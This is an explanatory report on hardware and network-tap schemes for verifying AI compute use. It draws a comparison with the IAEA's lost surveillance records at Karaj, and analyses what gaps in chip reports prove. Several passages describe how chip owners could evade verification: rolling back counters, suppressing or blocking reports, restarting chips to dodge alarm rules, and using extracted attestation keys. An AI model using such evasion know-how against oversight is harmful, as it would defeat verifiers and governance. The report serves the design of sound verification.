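*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a smaller guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. It signs claims about the chip's work with a private key, which a separate mechanism erases if someone breaches the enclosure. A developer could prove that a model took less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the exact figure.

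The simplest form of logging uses snapshots of the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe it as follows:

1. The device takes snapshots at random moments and stores a hash of each one in secure hardware.
2. At an audit, the developer supplies the full snapshots, along with the code and input data that explain how the chip got from one to the next.
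3. The auditor checks the snapshots against the hashes and examines the explanation.

The device could also log the programs the chip ran and its network traffic. These logs might stay on the device unless an incident occurred, like the data in an aircraft's flight recorder, or they might go to a regulator after a delay to protect trade secrets.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of every operation would take about 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or about 78 gigabytes over 90 days. They call for enough ordinary non-volatile memory to hold months of logs, plus some secure non-volatile memory to detect changes to them. Intel's counter service similarly used one hash in the chipset to protect a whole database on disk. A power cut between writing to the ordinary memory and writing to the secure memory could again leave the two mismatched, and Petrie and Aarne do not specify how the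 device would recover.

They also do not specify sequence numbers for log entries or reports. The guarantee processor could assign these numbers and store the latest one in secure memory. The auditor would then know how many entries to expect and notice a missing one at the next audit, perhaps months later.

### Counting operations across many chips

Regulators often use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic steps of arithmetic) behind a model as a rough measure of its capability. Large models train on thousands of chips, so no single chip's counter gives the total. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, the count travels with the data:

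1. Each chip switches off for long enough to lose everything in its memory, then restarts.
2. Its interlock, the component through which all its data passes, creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole FLOP log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions it has not seen before. For the others, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

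Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Keeping the higher count for each entry when logs are combined also prevents an old log from lowering a newer one. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes.

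The count resets to zero at every power cycle. This would defeat an ordinary usage limit, but it is safe here because the power cycle also erases the results of the counted work. To continue training, the developer has to reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, which can include a signed log of the operations that produced it.

A dishonest developer might remove that log and present the checkpoint as ordinary outside data. The interlock therefore records a hash of all incoming outside data. Someone must later show either that an auditor inspected the data or that it already existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and 27 months of waiting between them. (Petrie and Aarne give 30 months.)

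A model's count can also fall innocently when a training run crashes and resumes from an older checkpoint. The work done since that checkpoint no longer contributes to the model, so the total should drop to the checkpoint's figure. Crashes are common in large runs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days.

The FLOP log measures the computing used for a particular model, not everything the chip has done. An auditor who wanted a chip's lifetime total would have to add up all its sessions. Session IDs are not consecutive, so the auditor could not tell from them whether a session was missing. Recording a persistent boot count with each session ID would help reveal missing sessions.

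### One request through a network tap

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) assumes that rival governments will never trust the same chip. The design leaves the AI chips unmodified and monitors the cables around them with network taps, which copy the traffic passing through. The taps would be fixed circuits with no software to attack.

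Suppose a user sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The system first captures evidence:

1. The question enters through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable, mixed with other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and signs the hashes. It can't tell where the question begins or ends.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits, so both the owner and the verifier receive and store them. Each party records the arrival times itself, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in the last digits of a timestamp.
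4. The owner recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The owner keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.

The check may come much later:

6. The verifier picks hashes at random, including one from this exchange, and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated group of computers in the data centre.
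7. The owner supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries, and the details needed to repeat the computation exactly, such as the model's weights, the type of chip, and how many requests it processed together.
8. Computers trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party separately check the hashes and run the model again. Each can use a fast, untrusted chip for this, as long as it withholds the claimed answer from that chip.
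9. The computers check whether the work broke any agreed rules and compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both parties. The user's question and answer never leave the building.

If the owner can't supply data that matches a hash, the owner fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the computers' results differ from each other, an investigation follows, since the cause may be a fault.

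The verifier needs surprisingly few samples. If a fraction p of the workloads break the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an owner who breaks the rules in 1% of workloads, however large the data centre is. But if only one workload in a million breaks the rules, the verifier has just a 0.3% chance of finding a violation, even with 3,000 checks.

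The example concerns a model answering a question. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The taps would have to surround the entire training cluster or handle the very fast links inside it.

### Who would notice a missing hash

Random checks can't reveal a missing hash, because the verifier can only choose from the hashes it has received. The manifest refers to hashes by number, but Cankaya does not specify who assigns the numbers. The simplest arrangement would be for the owner and the verifier to each number the hashes as they arrive. Both would then have a record of the last number, so the tap would not have to store it through a power cut.

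The verifier would notice if the hashes stopped altogether. A single missing hash is harder to detect, because the hashes pass through a gateway that the owner controls. The gateway is meant to remove hidden signals, but it could also drop a hash before anyone outside had numbered it. The design sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the verifier's equipment in the data centre, which can compare it with what the tap sent. That equipment needs a secure way to raise an alarm, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

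Cankaya also suggests that the taps could sign the top hash of a growing hash tree. The verifier would then discover an omission when the next top hash arrived. A TrInc-style counter in the tap would serve a similar purpose. In either case, the tap would have to keep some state through a power cut.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps that log random samples of the traffic instead of hashing all of it. This reduces the amount of data, but a missing sample would be harder to notice unless the verifier knew when to expect one.

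### Idle, moved and replaced chips

The guarantee processor stays with its chip, while a tap stays with its cable. The two designs therefore respond differently to ordinary events in a data centre:

| Event | FlexHEG device | Network tap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is idle | The log shows no work while the device has power | Hashes cover only other traffic, or stop |
| Chip moves | The log and signing key move with it | The tap remains, and hashes continue if other chips use the cable |
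| New chip replaces it | The new device has its own key and an empty log | Hashes continue as before |

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate any device that missed one. The signal is meant to reveal tampering, but it would also help distinguish an idle chip from one that had stopped reporting. A chip switched off for maintenance would presumably miss its signals too, so the owner would have to announce the work in advance.

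Lack of traffic on a cable is weak evidence that the chips behind it are idle, because they could be training a model without sending anything out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent the owner from secretly exporting the results through the tapped cables, not to prevent the work itself. Their working paper adds an optional memory test, in which the verifier fills the chips' memory with random data and then asks for parts of it back. The test leaves no room for a hidden model, but it interrupts the chips' work and takes tens of minutes for a group of a few hundred.

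*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to account for idle time. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks part of it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 700,000, the rest might be idle time or hidden work, but the hidden work can't exceed 20,000 chip-hours.

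The auditor needs to collect a FlexHEG device's log before the owner scraps the device, because the replacement has no record of the old chip's work. A tap has no such log to lose, but the verifier would need guards or cameras to detect that a chip had left the building. A FlexHEG device could be required to get permission from an outside authority before it exchanges data with other devices. The request would identify each device, so the authority would learn when a chip joined a different cluster.

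### Why sending a hash out prevents rollback

Suppose a chip has logged five jobs, and its owner wants to hide the next three. The owner copies the device's memory, including the secure part, runs jobs 6 to 8, and then restores the copy:

| Event | Log kept only on the device | Hash of each entry sent out at once |
|---|---|---|
| Owner copies the memory | Log ends at job 5 | Verifier has hashes 1 to 5 |
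| Chip runs three more jobs | Log ends at job 8 | Verifier has hashes 1 to 8 |
| Owner restores the copy | Log ends at job 5 | Verifier still has hashes 1 to 8 |
| Auditor checks the log | Log appears complete | Entries 6 to 8 are missing |

To hide the jobs from a log stored only locally, the owner has to get through the enclosure and reset the secure memory without destroying the signing key. This would be difficult, but Petrie and Aarne include resetting a FLOP counter among the physical attacks they consider. The same attack can't change a hash that the verifier already has, and the owner can't invent a different job to match that hash because finding other data with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

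A FlexHEG device could get most of this protection by sending the verifier a hash of its entire log every hour. The log itself would stay private, and a rollback could remove at most about an hour of records without contradicting a hash the verifier had received. The owner could still block the hashes before starting a secret job, but the verifier would notice that they had stopped. If the device recorded a false description of a job, the hash would only prevent anyone from changing it later.

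### No output until the log confirms

In Cankaya's design, a workload's results can leave the data centre even if its hash never reaches the verifier. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that closes a similar gap. CORDE runs AI assistants in TEEs and lets users see what data the assistants have sent to outside services. An assistant can't send a user's data until a separate log, also in a TEE, has confirmed a record of the contents, the recipient and the reason.

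The log numbers each user's records consecutively and keeps the latest number in protected memory, with copies on several machines. Users check for missing records much as a verifier does with TrInc, by having the log sign a nonce together with the latest number. The assistant and the user also check that they are using a log with the same public key, so the provider can't write to one log and show the user another.

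If too many of the log's machines crash, a replacement log starts with a new key. Users then get an error instead of a shorter list that appears complete. This guarantee assumes that the operator can't clone the log's running state or roll it back.

In a test with 723 tasks, each confirmation took about 43 milliseconds, and the average task took 0.44% longer. A FlexHEG interlock could use the same rule by holding back a job's results until a log run by the verifier had confirmed the record. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design that also passes all traffic through a device belonging to the verifier, which would be well suited to applying this rule. An owner who suppressed a record would then lose the results, but a network failure would also delay the results of honest work.

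### How ready the designs are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip FLOP counting and FlexHEG claims are both rated "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power use, which falls far short of a signed workload log.

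NVIDIA's H100 chip already has counters for FLOPs and memory use. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance because they were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the chips would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Petrie and Aarne think add-on hardware could be in use within two to four years if it is easy to integrate.

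Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, and ordinary network taps are already in commercial use. Germany's main stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed as the design requires, and the secure alarm channel is still an unsolved problem. Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include network taps, but the taps alone would probably count as near-term on Ansari's scale, while the complete system still requires R&D.

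Both designs depend on physical inspection, the only verification method that Ansari rates as currently deployable. Inspectors would have to check one design for damaged enclosures and the other for cables that bypass the taps.

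## Missing surveillance records at Karaj

Nuclear inspectors have already had to assess a gap in records that the inspected party held. In June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack hit a workshop at Karaj in Iran, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras. The IAEA lost the recordings from one of them, and then had no cameras in the workshop for about six months.

The workshop made rotor tubes, which spin inside gas centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints between a tube's sections. Iran uses the centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched enough, a weapon. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so inspectors want to know how many of these parts exist and where they are.

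### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors count and measure items on one visit, then rely on devices to monitor them until the next. If the devices show that nothing unexplained has happened, the earlier count still holds and the inspectors can build on it. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

A seal is a tag that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark, so it suits equipment that should stay untouched. On 22 January 2022, after Iran had decided to make the parts at Esfahan instead, inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj. Iran later moved the machines to its Natanz site. On 4 April the inspectors found them all still under seal and concluded that they were not operating, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), one of a series of IAEA reports with that title. Because the seals were intact, the inspectors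 did not need camera footage from the ten weeks in between.

Equipment in use needs a camera, because a seal would stop the work. Cameras need more care than seals. The IAEA's standard practice is to service a device at least every three months if it does not regularly send its data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The recordings also need their own seal, or the owner of the site could replace them.

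### Footage that nobody could watch yet

From January 2016 the IAEA monitored Iran's commitments under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the agreement's extra transparency measures. Iran no longer declared how many rotor tubes and bellows it made, or let inspectors check its stock of them.

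As a stopgap, Iran let the cameras keep recording and stored the data in the country under seal. The IAEA could see the data only if Iran returned to the agreement, so it had no current information about the parts but could expect to fill in the history later. This is much like keeping a log on an AI chip until an audit.

The stopgap ran for three months, and the two sides then extended it to 24 June 2021. After that date, the IAEA had only informal indications from Iran that the equipment was still running.

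### The missing recorder

The attack came on 23 June, one day before the extension ran out. Iran then removed the cameras. On 9 July the IAEA asked to check them, got no reply, and asked again on 12 August. It also asked to have working cameras in place before production resumed.

Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack, at a site belonging to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (7 September 2021) describes one camera as destroyed and another as severely damaged. The other two appeared intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining them, so they did not know whether the data was readable. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the remains. On 6 September, the IAEA asked Iran to find them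 and explain why they were missing.

The IAEA's three-month servicing limit was due to expire around 24 August, which implies that inspectors had last serviced the equipment around 24 May. If so, the missing medium held about a month of footage from one camera.

Iran said the attack had also destroyed the storage device, an explanation that Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* attributes to an unnamed official at the atomic energy organisation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the footage was missing, Business Recorder reported in December 2021. The remains included no fragment of the recording unit or the storage medium, according to the IAEA's report of 19 November 2021.

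The lack of fragments counts against Iran's account, but not decisively, because the inspectors never saw the debris where it fell. They would have received the same remains whether a cleaner had thrown the fragments away or an official had kept the recorder because of what it showed.

### Six months without cameras

Losing a month of footage from one of four cameras would have been a small loss on its own, but Iran did not let the IAEA install replacement cameras afterwards, which left a larger gap in the records.

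On 12 September Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service their equipment and replace its storage media. Between 20 and 22 September Iran allowed this everywhere it was due except at Karaj. The IAEA then offered to install new cameras if the workshop was ready to operate, or only to confirm that production had not restarted if it was still under repair. Iran turned the inspectors away on 26 September, and they could do neither, according to the IAEA's update that day.

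Iran said the agreement did not cover Karaj and refused two more requests in October. It also told the IAEA that Iranian security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Grossi rejected the idea because the IAEA checks its cameras on delivery and keeps them under its own surveillance from then on. He refused to lift the cameras' legal immunity, but agreed that Iranian officials could examine them with inspectors present.

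Suspicion of the cameras is a stronger reason to refuse new ones than to refuse a visit by inspectors who only want to see whether the machines are idle. But a government might still want to keep all outsiders away from a site that had just been attacked, so the refusal isn't conclusive. It did remove the easiest way to limit the damage from the missing records. Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites a press report that the workshop had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August, with no evidence that Iran had diverted any.

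The dispute ended on 15 December. Under terms the IAEA reported that day, Iranian officials would examine a sample camera, and the IAEA would reinstall cameras before the end of the month. The IAEA reinstalled them on time, but the agreement did not address the missing footage. The cameras stayed at Karaj only until 22 January, when production moved.

| Period | Monitoring at Karaj | What the IAEA could hope to check later |
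|---|---|---|
| 23 February to about 24 May 2021 | Four cameras, data sealed in Iran | Footage, if Iran released it |
| About 24 May to 23 June 2021 | Four cameras, one recording later missing | Footage from three cameras at most |
| 23 June to late December 2021 | None | No footage |
| Late December 2021 to 22 January 2022 | Replacement cameras, data sealed in Iran | Footage, if Iran released it |
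| From 22 January 2022 | Seals on the idle machines | Whether the seals were intact |

### What the IAEA concluded

The IAEA's assessment became firmer over time. In September 2021 it said it could not at that time recover continuity of knowledge over what the cameras had recorded. On 24 November Grossi told reporters that he was "close to the point" where he could not guarantee continuity of knowledge at Karaj, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran Stonewalls IAEA*. In its report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA said it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows made since February 2021.

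The IAEA did not conclude that Iran had diverted parts. It did not even conclude that the workshop had operated during the gap. Its wording was that it was "not certain that no production had taken place" before the new cameras went in. Outside analysts were also careful. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a research group in Washington, wrote that the gap raised doubt about whether the IAEA could ever establish if Iran had diverted components. (It dates the end of the gap to January 2022, while the IAEA puts the new cameras in December 2021.)

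If Iran returned to the agreement and declared its production, the IAEA could still check the declaration against the surviving footage. Suppose the footage showed 50 tubes leaving the workshop in April 2021. If Iran declared 40 for that month, the IAEA would know that the declaration was false. If Iran declared 50, the April figure would match the footage, but the IAEA could not use the footage to check the figure for October.

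### Building a new baseline

When the account has a break in it, inspectors need a new starting point, called a baseline. The IAEA's report of 10 November 2022 sets out most of the procedure:

1. Iran declares what it has made since February 2021 and hands over all the related records.
2. The IAEA checks that the recorded data is authentic, complete and accurate, and compares it with the declarations.
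3. Inspectors test the records by other means, including the wider access that Iran would grant under an additional protocol to its inspection agreement.

They would also count the parts Iran still has. The count then becomes the figure from which later monitoring starts.

A count can't recover the lost period, though, because inspectors can only count what they are shown or manage to find. The following figures for rotor tubes are invented:

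| | Iran's declaration | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Last verified stock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made on camera | +400 | +400 |
| Made during the gap | +100 | +200 |
| Scrapped | −50 | −50 |
| Moved to a secret site | 0 | −100 |
| Stock at declared sites | 1,450 | 1,450 |

Inspectors would count 1,450 tubes in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they would need other evidence, such as how much carbon fibre the workshop had used. Even that check was weak in Iran's case, because by September 2021 the IAEA could not confirm to what extent Iran was making tubes from carbon fibre that had never been under continuous monitoring.

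Inspectors also cannot safely assume that the workshop carried on at its old pace. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed all the equipment it had installed for the JCPOA, including 27 cameras. This left a much larger gap than the earlier one at Karaj, and the IAEA said it could not rule out that activity after the removal differed significantly from what it had seen before.

When the removal began, the IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the existing data if the equipment was back within three to four weeks. By the IAEA's report of 7 September 2022, more than 12 weeks had passed, and it expected considerable difficulty in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges with the position before February 2021, even with complete records and accurate data. By November the gap had reached five months, and the IAEA warned that any new baseline would take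 considerable time to establish and would remain somewhat uncertain.

The position has since worsened. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further attacks followed in February 2026. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's report of 4 June, states that the agency could give no information about Iran's current inventory of centrifuges because it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021. The attacks affected Iran's main enrichment plants, so a full count would probably be harder now even if Iran allowed one.

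### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The owner of a governed chip would be in much the same position as Iran at Karaj. Iran controlled the building, took down the cameras and decided when inspectors could see them, while a chip's owner controls the power, the network and the room. In both cases, an accident or attack can destroy evidence, and someone can use a real accident to hide something else.

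Ansari argues that chip governance should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA verification does, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. At Karaj, the IAEA learned which recording was missing and when its cameras had stopped covering the workshop, but it could not find out what the workshop had made. The value of tamper evidence therefore depends on how much inspectors can reconstruct afterwards, which differs between centrifuge parts and computation.

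A rotor tube made in October 2021 may still exist years later. Someone has to store it, and if it is used in a working centrifuge, the plant may leave traces of enriched uranium. Samples that inspectors took at Natanz in April 2021, for example, contained uranium enriched to as much as 63%, above Iran's 60% target. By contrast, a chip that has finished a month of training can look the same as one that has been idle. The main product of training is a file of model weights, which the owner can copy or hide on an ordinary disk.

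Inspectors could still count the chips, so a new baseline would work well for finding missing hardware. It would not show how much the chips were used during the gap in the records, because the count gives only the maximum possible chip-hours. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to that maximum.

Electricity records might narrow the range. When the IAEA lost access to data from Iran's heavy water plant, it used commercial satellite images to judge that the plant was still operating, but it couldn't tell from them how much the plant produced. Power records have a similar limitation. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

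Chip records have the advantage of being small enough to copy. Storing a hash of the Karaj footage in Vienna would have been little help, because a hash can identify a lost recording but can't replace it. If Vienna had instead held an encrypted copy and Iran had kept the key, the copy would have survived the attack. Iran could still have withheld the key, but it could not have blamed the attack for the loss. A verifier could hold an encrypted copy of a chip's whole log on the same terms.

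## What a discontinuity in chip reports would and would not prove

A verifier of governed chips would face questions like those at Karaj every day. Among tens of thousands of reporting chips, some would crash, lose their network connection or need repair, and any of these could break a chip's series of numbered reports. The verifier would have to decide which breaks to investigate and what each one could prove.

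The table below lists the five patterns with example numbers. It assumes that every report contains a nonce from the verifier. The fourth column also assumes that the counter can't go down and that only this chip holds its signing key.

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Hostile causes | If the counter and key are sound | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: 57 after 60 | Replaced board, counter deleted during a repair | Restored copy of the counter, second device with the same key | The values come from different counters | Counter's identity, repair records, examination of the chip |
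| Duplicate: two different reports numbered 57 | Crash before the device saved the number, firmware bug | Rollback, cloning | At least one number did not come from a new increment | Boot seeds and nonces in both reports |
| Jump: 1,029 to 1,280 with one reported event | Power cut, skipped numbers | Suppressed reports | At most 250 counted events are unexplained | Reset count, counter's block size, job records |
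| Gap: 11, then 14 | Lost packets, full buffer, fault at the verifier | Host withheld reports | The chip used or skipped 12 and 13 | Late copies that fit the hash chain |
| Silence: nothing after 14 | Power or network failure, broken chip | Host blocks reports while the chip works | Nothing follows about the time after 14 | The next report, or a visit |

### Regressions and duplicates

Late delivery can look like a regression. The chip might sign report 57 on Monday and report 60 on Tuesday, and the network might deliver them in reverse order. The verifier can use nonces to distinguish the two cases. If report 57 contains a nonce that the verifier sent only after receiving report 60, the chip signed report 57 after report 60.

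A sound monotonic counter can't go backwards. If a chip reports a lower value than before, either the value came from a different counter, perhaps after a reinstallation like those that deleted SGX counters, or the counter wasn't sound. An honest operator can usually document a repair, and a replacement chip should have a new key. Permission to restore old state doesn't explain a lower value under a scheme like REBOUND, which gives the restored state a higher number. If no innocent explanation fits, the verifier has good grounds to examine the chip.

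A drop in the counter is strong evidence that something happened to it, but the size of the drop doesn't show how many events are missing or how much work the chip did. If the counter falls from 60 to 57, far more than three events might be missing, because it could have climbed to 400 before somebody restored an old copy of its state.

A repeated counter value matters only if the counter should rise with every report. A chip that counts completed jobs will correctly report the same value twice if it is idle between reports. When each report should have its own value, the boot seed (a new value created at each start) can help identify the cause of a duplicate. Suppose the verifier orders the reports by their nonces and the seeds run A, B, A, B. A device can't return to a session it has ended, so two instances must have been running at once. If the seeds run A, A, B, B, the device may have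 restarted and reused counter values, by accident or because of a rollback.

The verifier can also prove duplicates to others. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes protocols in which a party that detects cheating gets a certificate to show a judge, and a dishonest party can't forge one to frame someone innocent. Two different signed reports with the same number work much like such a certificate, since anyone with the chip's public key can check them. A regression is harder to prove because the judge also has to know when the verifier issued each nonce, and the verifier could lie about this unless a third party recorded the nonces at the time.

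### Jumps and gaps

A jump in the counter limits how many counted events can be missing from the reports. If the counter goes from 1,029 to 1,280 and the reports account for one event, at most 250 are missing. With an orderly TPM counter, a power cut could explain the whole gap of 250.

A verifier can test whether a power cut explains a gap, because the counter has to restart at a particular value. With blocks of 256, it restarts at 1,279, so the next event must be number 1,280. If the first report after the restart shows 1,300, the chip recorded 20 events before it that the power cut doesn't explain. The signed reset count should also have risen. Even if both values match, the host could have suppressed reports within the skipped range and then cut the power.

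A gap shows only that reports are missing or that the chip skipped their numbers. TrInc's statements show which of these happened. If reports 12 and 13 are missing, they might have been routine messages or the only record of a forbidden job. If every report contains a hash of the one before, the operator can't fill the gap with invented reports, but an honest operator who finds the originals in a buffer a week later can prove that they are genuine. A gap that the operator still can't fill after a reasonable search is therefore more suspicious than one filled within an hour.

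Gaps also matter less if each report includes running totals. Suppose report 11 gives the chip's lifetime use as 400 hours and report 14 gives it as 403. The verifier doesn't know what the chip did in between, but it knows the chip recorded only three hours of use.

### Silence

The host can stop the reports at any time by cutting the power or the network, and an accidental outage looks the same from outside. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines GPUs at a German computing centre that suddenly lost contact with their servers. Temperature, power use and other readings often looked normal until the failure. In all five incidents with complete data, some or all of the GPU's readings then disappeared.

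Some chips in a large fleet will always be offline. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, and found that each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 500 of 100,000 chips would be unavailable at any moment. One GPU error took a server out of service for 23 hours. Delta also had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, including one after a tornado disturbed the power supply, so there can be an innocent explanation even when every chip in a data centre stops reporting at once.

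The most useful evidence may come from the chip's first report after a gap. Suppose a chip sends no reports for ten days and its owner blames a power failure. If the next report shows an uptime of 12 days, the chip had power throughout, and the owner's explanation is wrong. If the boot count has risen by four, the chip has completed three sessions that the verifier has no record of. If the count has risen by one and the job counter hasn't moved, the report is consistent with the owner's account.

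*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another test of continuous power. The verifier sends the chip a password when the chip starts, and the chip keeps it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the chip can return the password when the verifier later asks for it, the chip has not lost power since receiving it.

If a chip never reports again, the verifier needs evidence from other sources. Power meters could show whether the equipment was drawing current. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the owner can choose the number format and the data for hidden work, which a meter can't detect. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to different amounts of computing. A site visit could at least establish whether the chip was still there and working.

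### What an unbroken series leaves open

A complete series of signed reports shows that one counter advanced as expected, but the owner could still be cheating in several ways. A cloned instance could be sending a second series to somebody else, as in the example with two verifiers, or sending no reports at all.

The chip could also do work that the counter never recorded, for example by running different firmware between reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a hardware counter that rises with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. A verifier could check this counter to see whether the chip had left the monitored software. The hardware counter would not detect a flaw in the signed firmware itself.

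Finally, someone with the chip's attestation key could have signed the reports. Researchers have extracted such keys from some processors (for example, Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). A person with a chip's key can produce a flawless sequence of reports, and Scher and Thiergart note that an owner could also use an extracted key to fake a chip's location.

A single chip with no gaps in its reports isn't suspicious. If 2% of honest chips have a gap in any given month, and the months are independent, about 30% will go five years without one. But an operator with 10,000 honest chips should expect gaps from about 200 of them each month. If there were none, the verifier would have reason to ask whether the operator's network was exceptionally reliable or whether software, rather than the chips, was writing the reports.

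### Two thousand honest gaps

How much a gap proves depends on how often honest chips have one. Consider an invented example with 100,000 chips, 10 of which the owners have tampered with. Each month, gaps appear in the reports of 2% of the honest chips and 50% of the tampered ones. That gives about 2,000 honest chips with gaps and 5 tampered ones:

5 ÷ (2,000 + 5) ≈ 0.25%.

A verifier that treated every gap as proof of tampering would be wrong about 399 times out of 400. A gap is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a particular chip is one of the ten that were tampered with from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400, a 25-fold increase.

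The verifier can narrow the search by ignoring gaps that match a reset in the chip's signed record. Suppose honest chips show an unmatched gap only once per 100,000 chips a month, while all five gaps from the tampered chips are unmatched. The verifier then gets about six alarms a month, and five are real. The result depends heavily on the honest rate:

| Honest chips that raise an alarm each month | Honest alarms | Tampered chips that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
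|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 (every gap counts) | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 83% |

An owner who knows the rule can evade it by restarting the chip whenever it withholds a report. If four of the five do this, the verifier gets one false alarm from an honest chip and one alarm from a tampered chip, and nine of the ten tampered chips go undetected that month. The verifier would also need to look for chips that reset unusually often.

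Repeated gaps can be weak evidence of tampering because honest faults tend to recur on the same machines. If each month were independent, an average of 1.25 tampered chips and fewer than one honest chip would have gaps three months running, so about 60% of the chips with three straight gaps would have been tampered with. If 100 honest chips had a persistent fault that caused a gap every month, that share would fall to about 1%.

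### How often GPU fleets fail

Several recent studies report failure rates of roughly the size used in the example. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. They also report that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) counts 58 incidents in a year on 128 older GPUs. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs and a 30-day month, the figures are:

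| Source | Reported rate | Events a month per 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | About 860, with eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs | About 1,840 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | One failure every 18 minutes | 2,400 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 58 incidents in a year on 128 GPUs | About 3,700 |

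*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites similar hardware failure rates from IBM, at 2–5% a month. The two figures from Meta differ almost threefold, so even one company's data gives only a rough estimate.

However, the number of failures may differ from the number of gaps in the reports. Eight of Lablup's 17 failures were of types that call for a GPU reset or a server reboot. Rebooting a server with eight GPUs could interrupt eight series of reports at once. Other failures affect only the software. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures.

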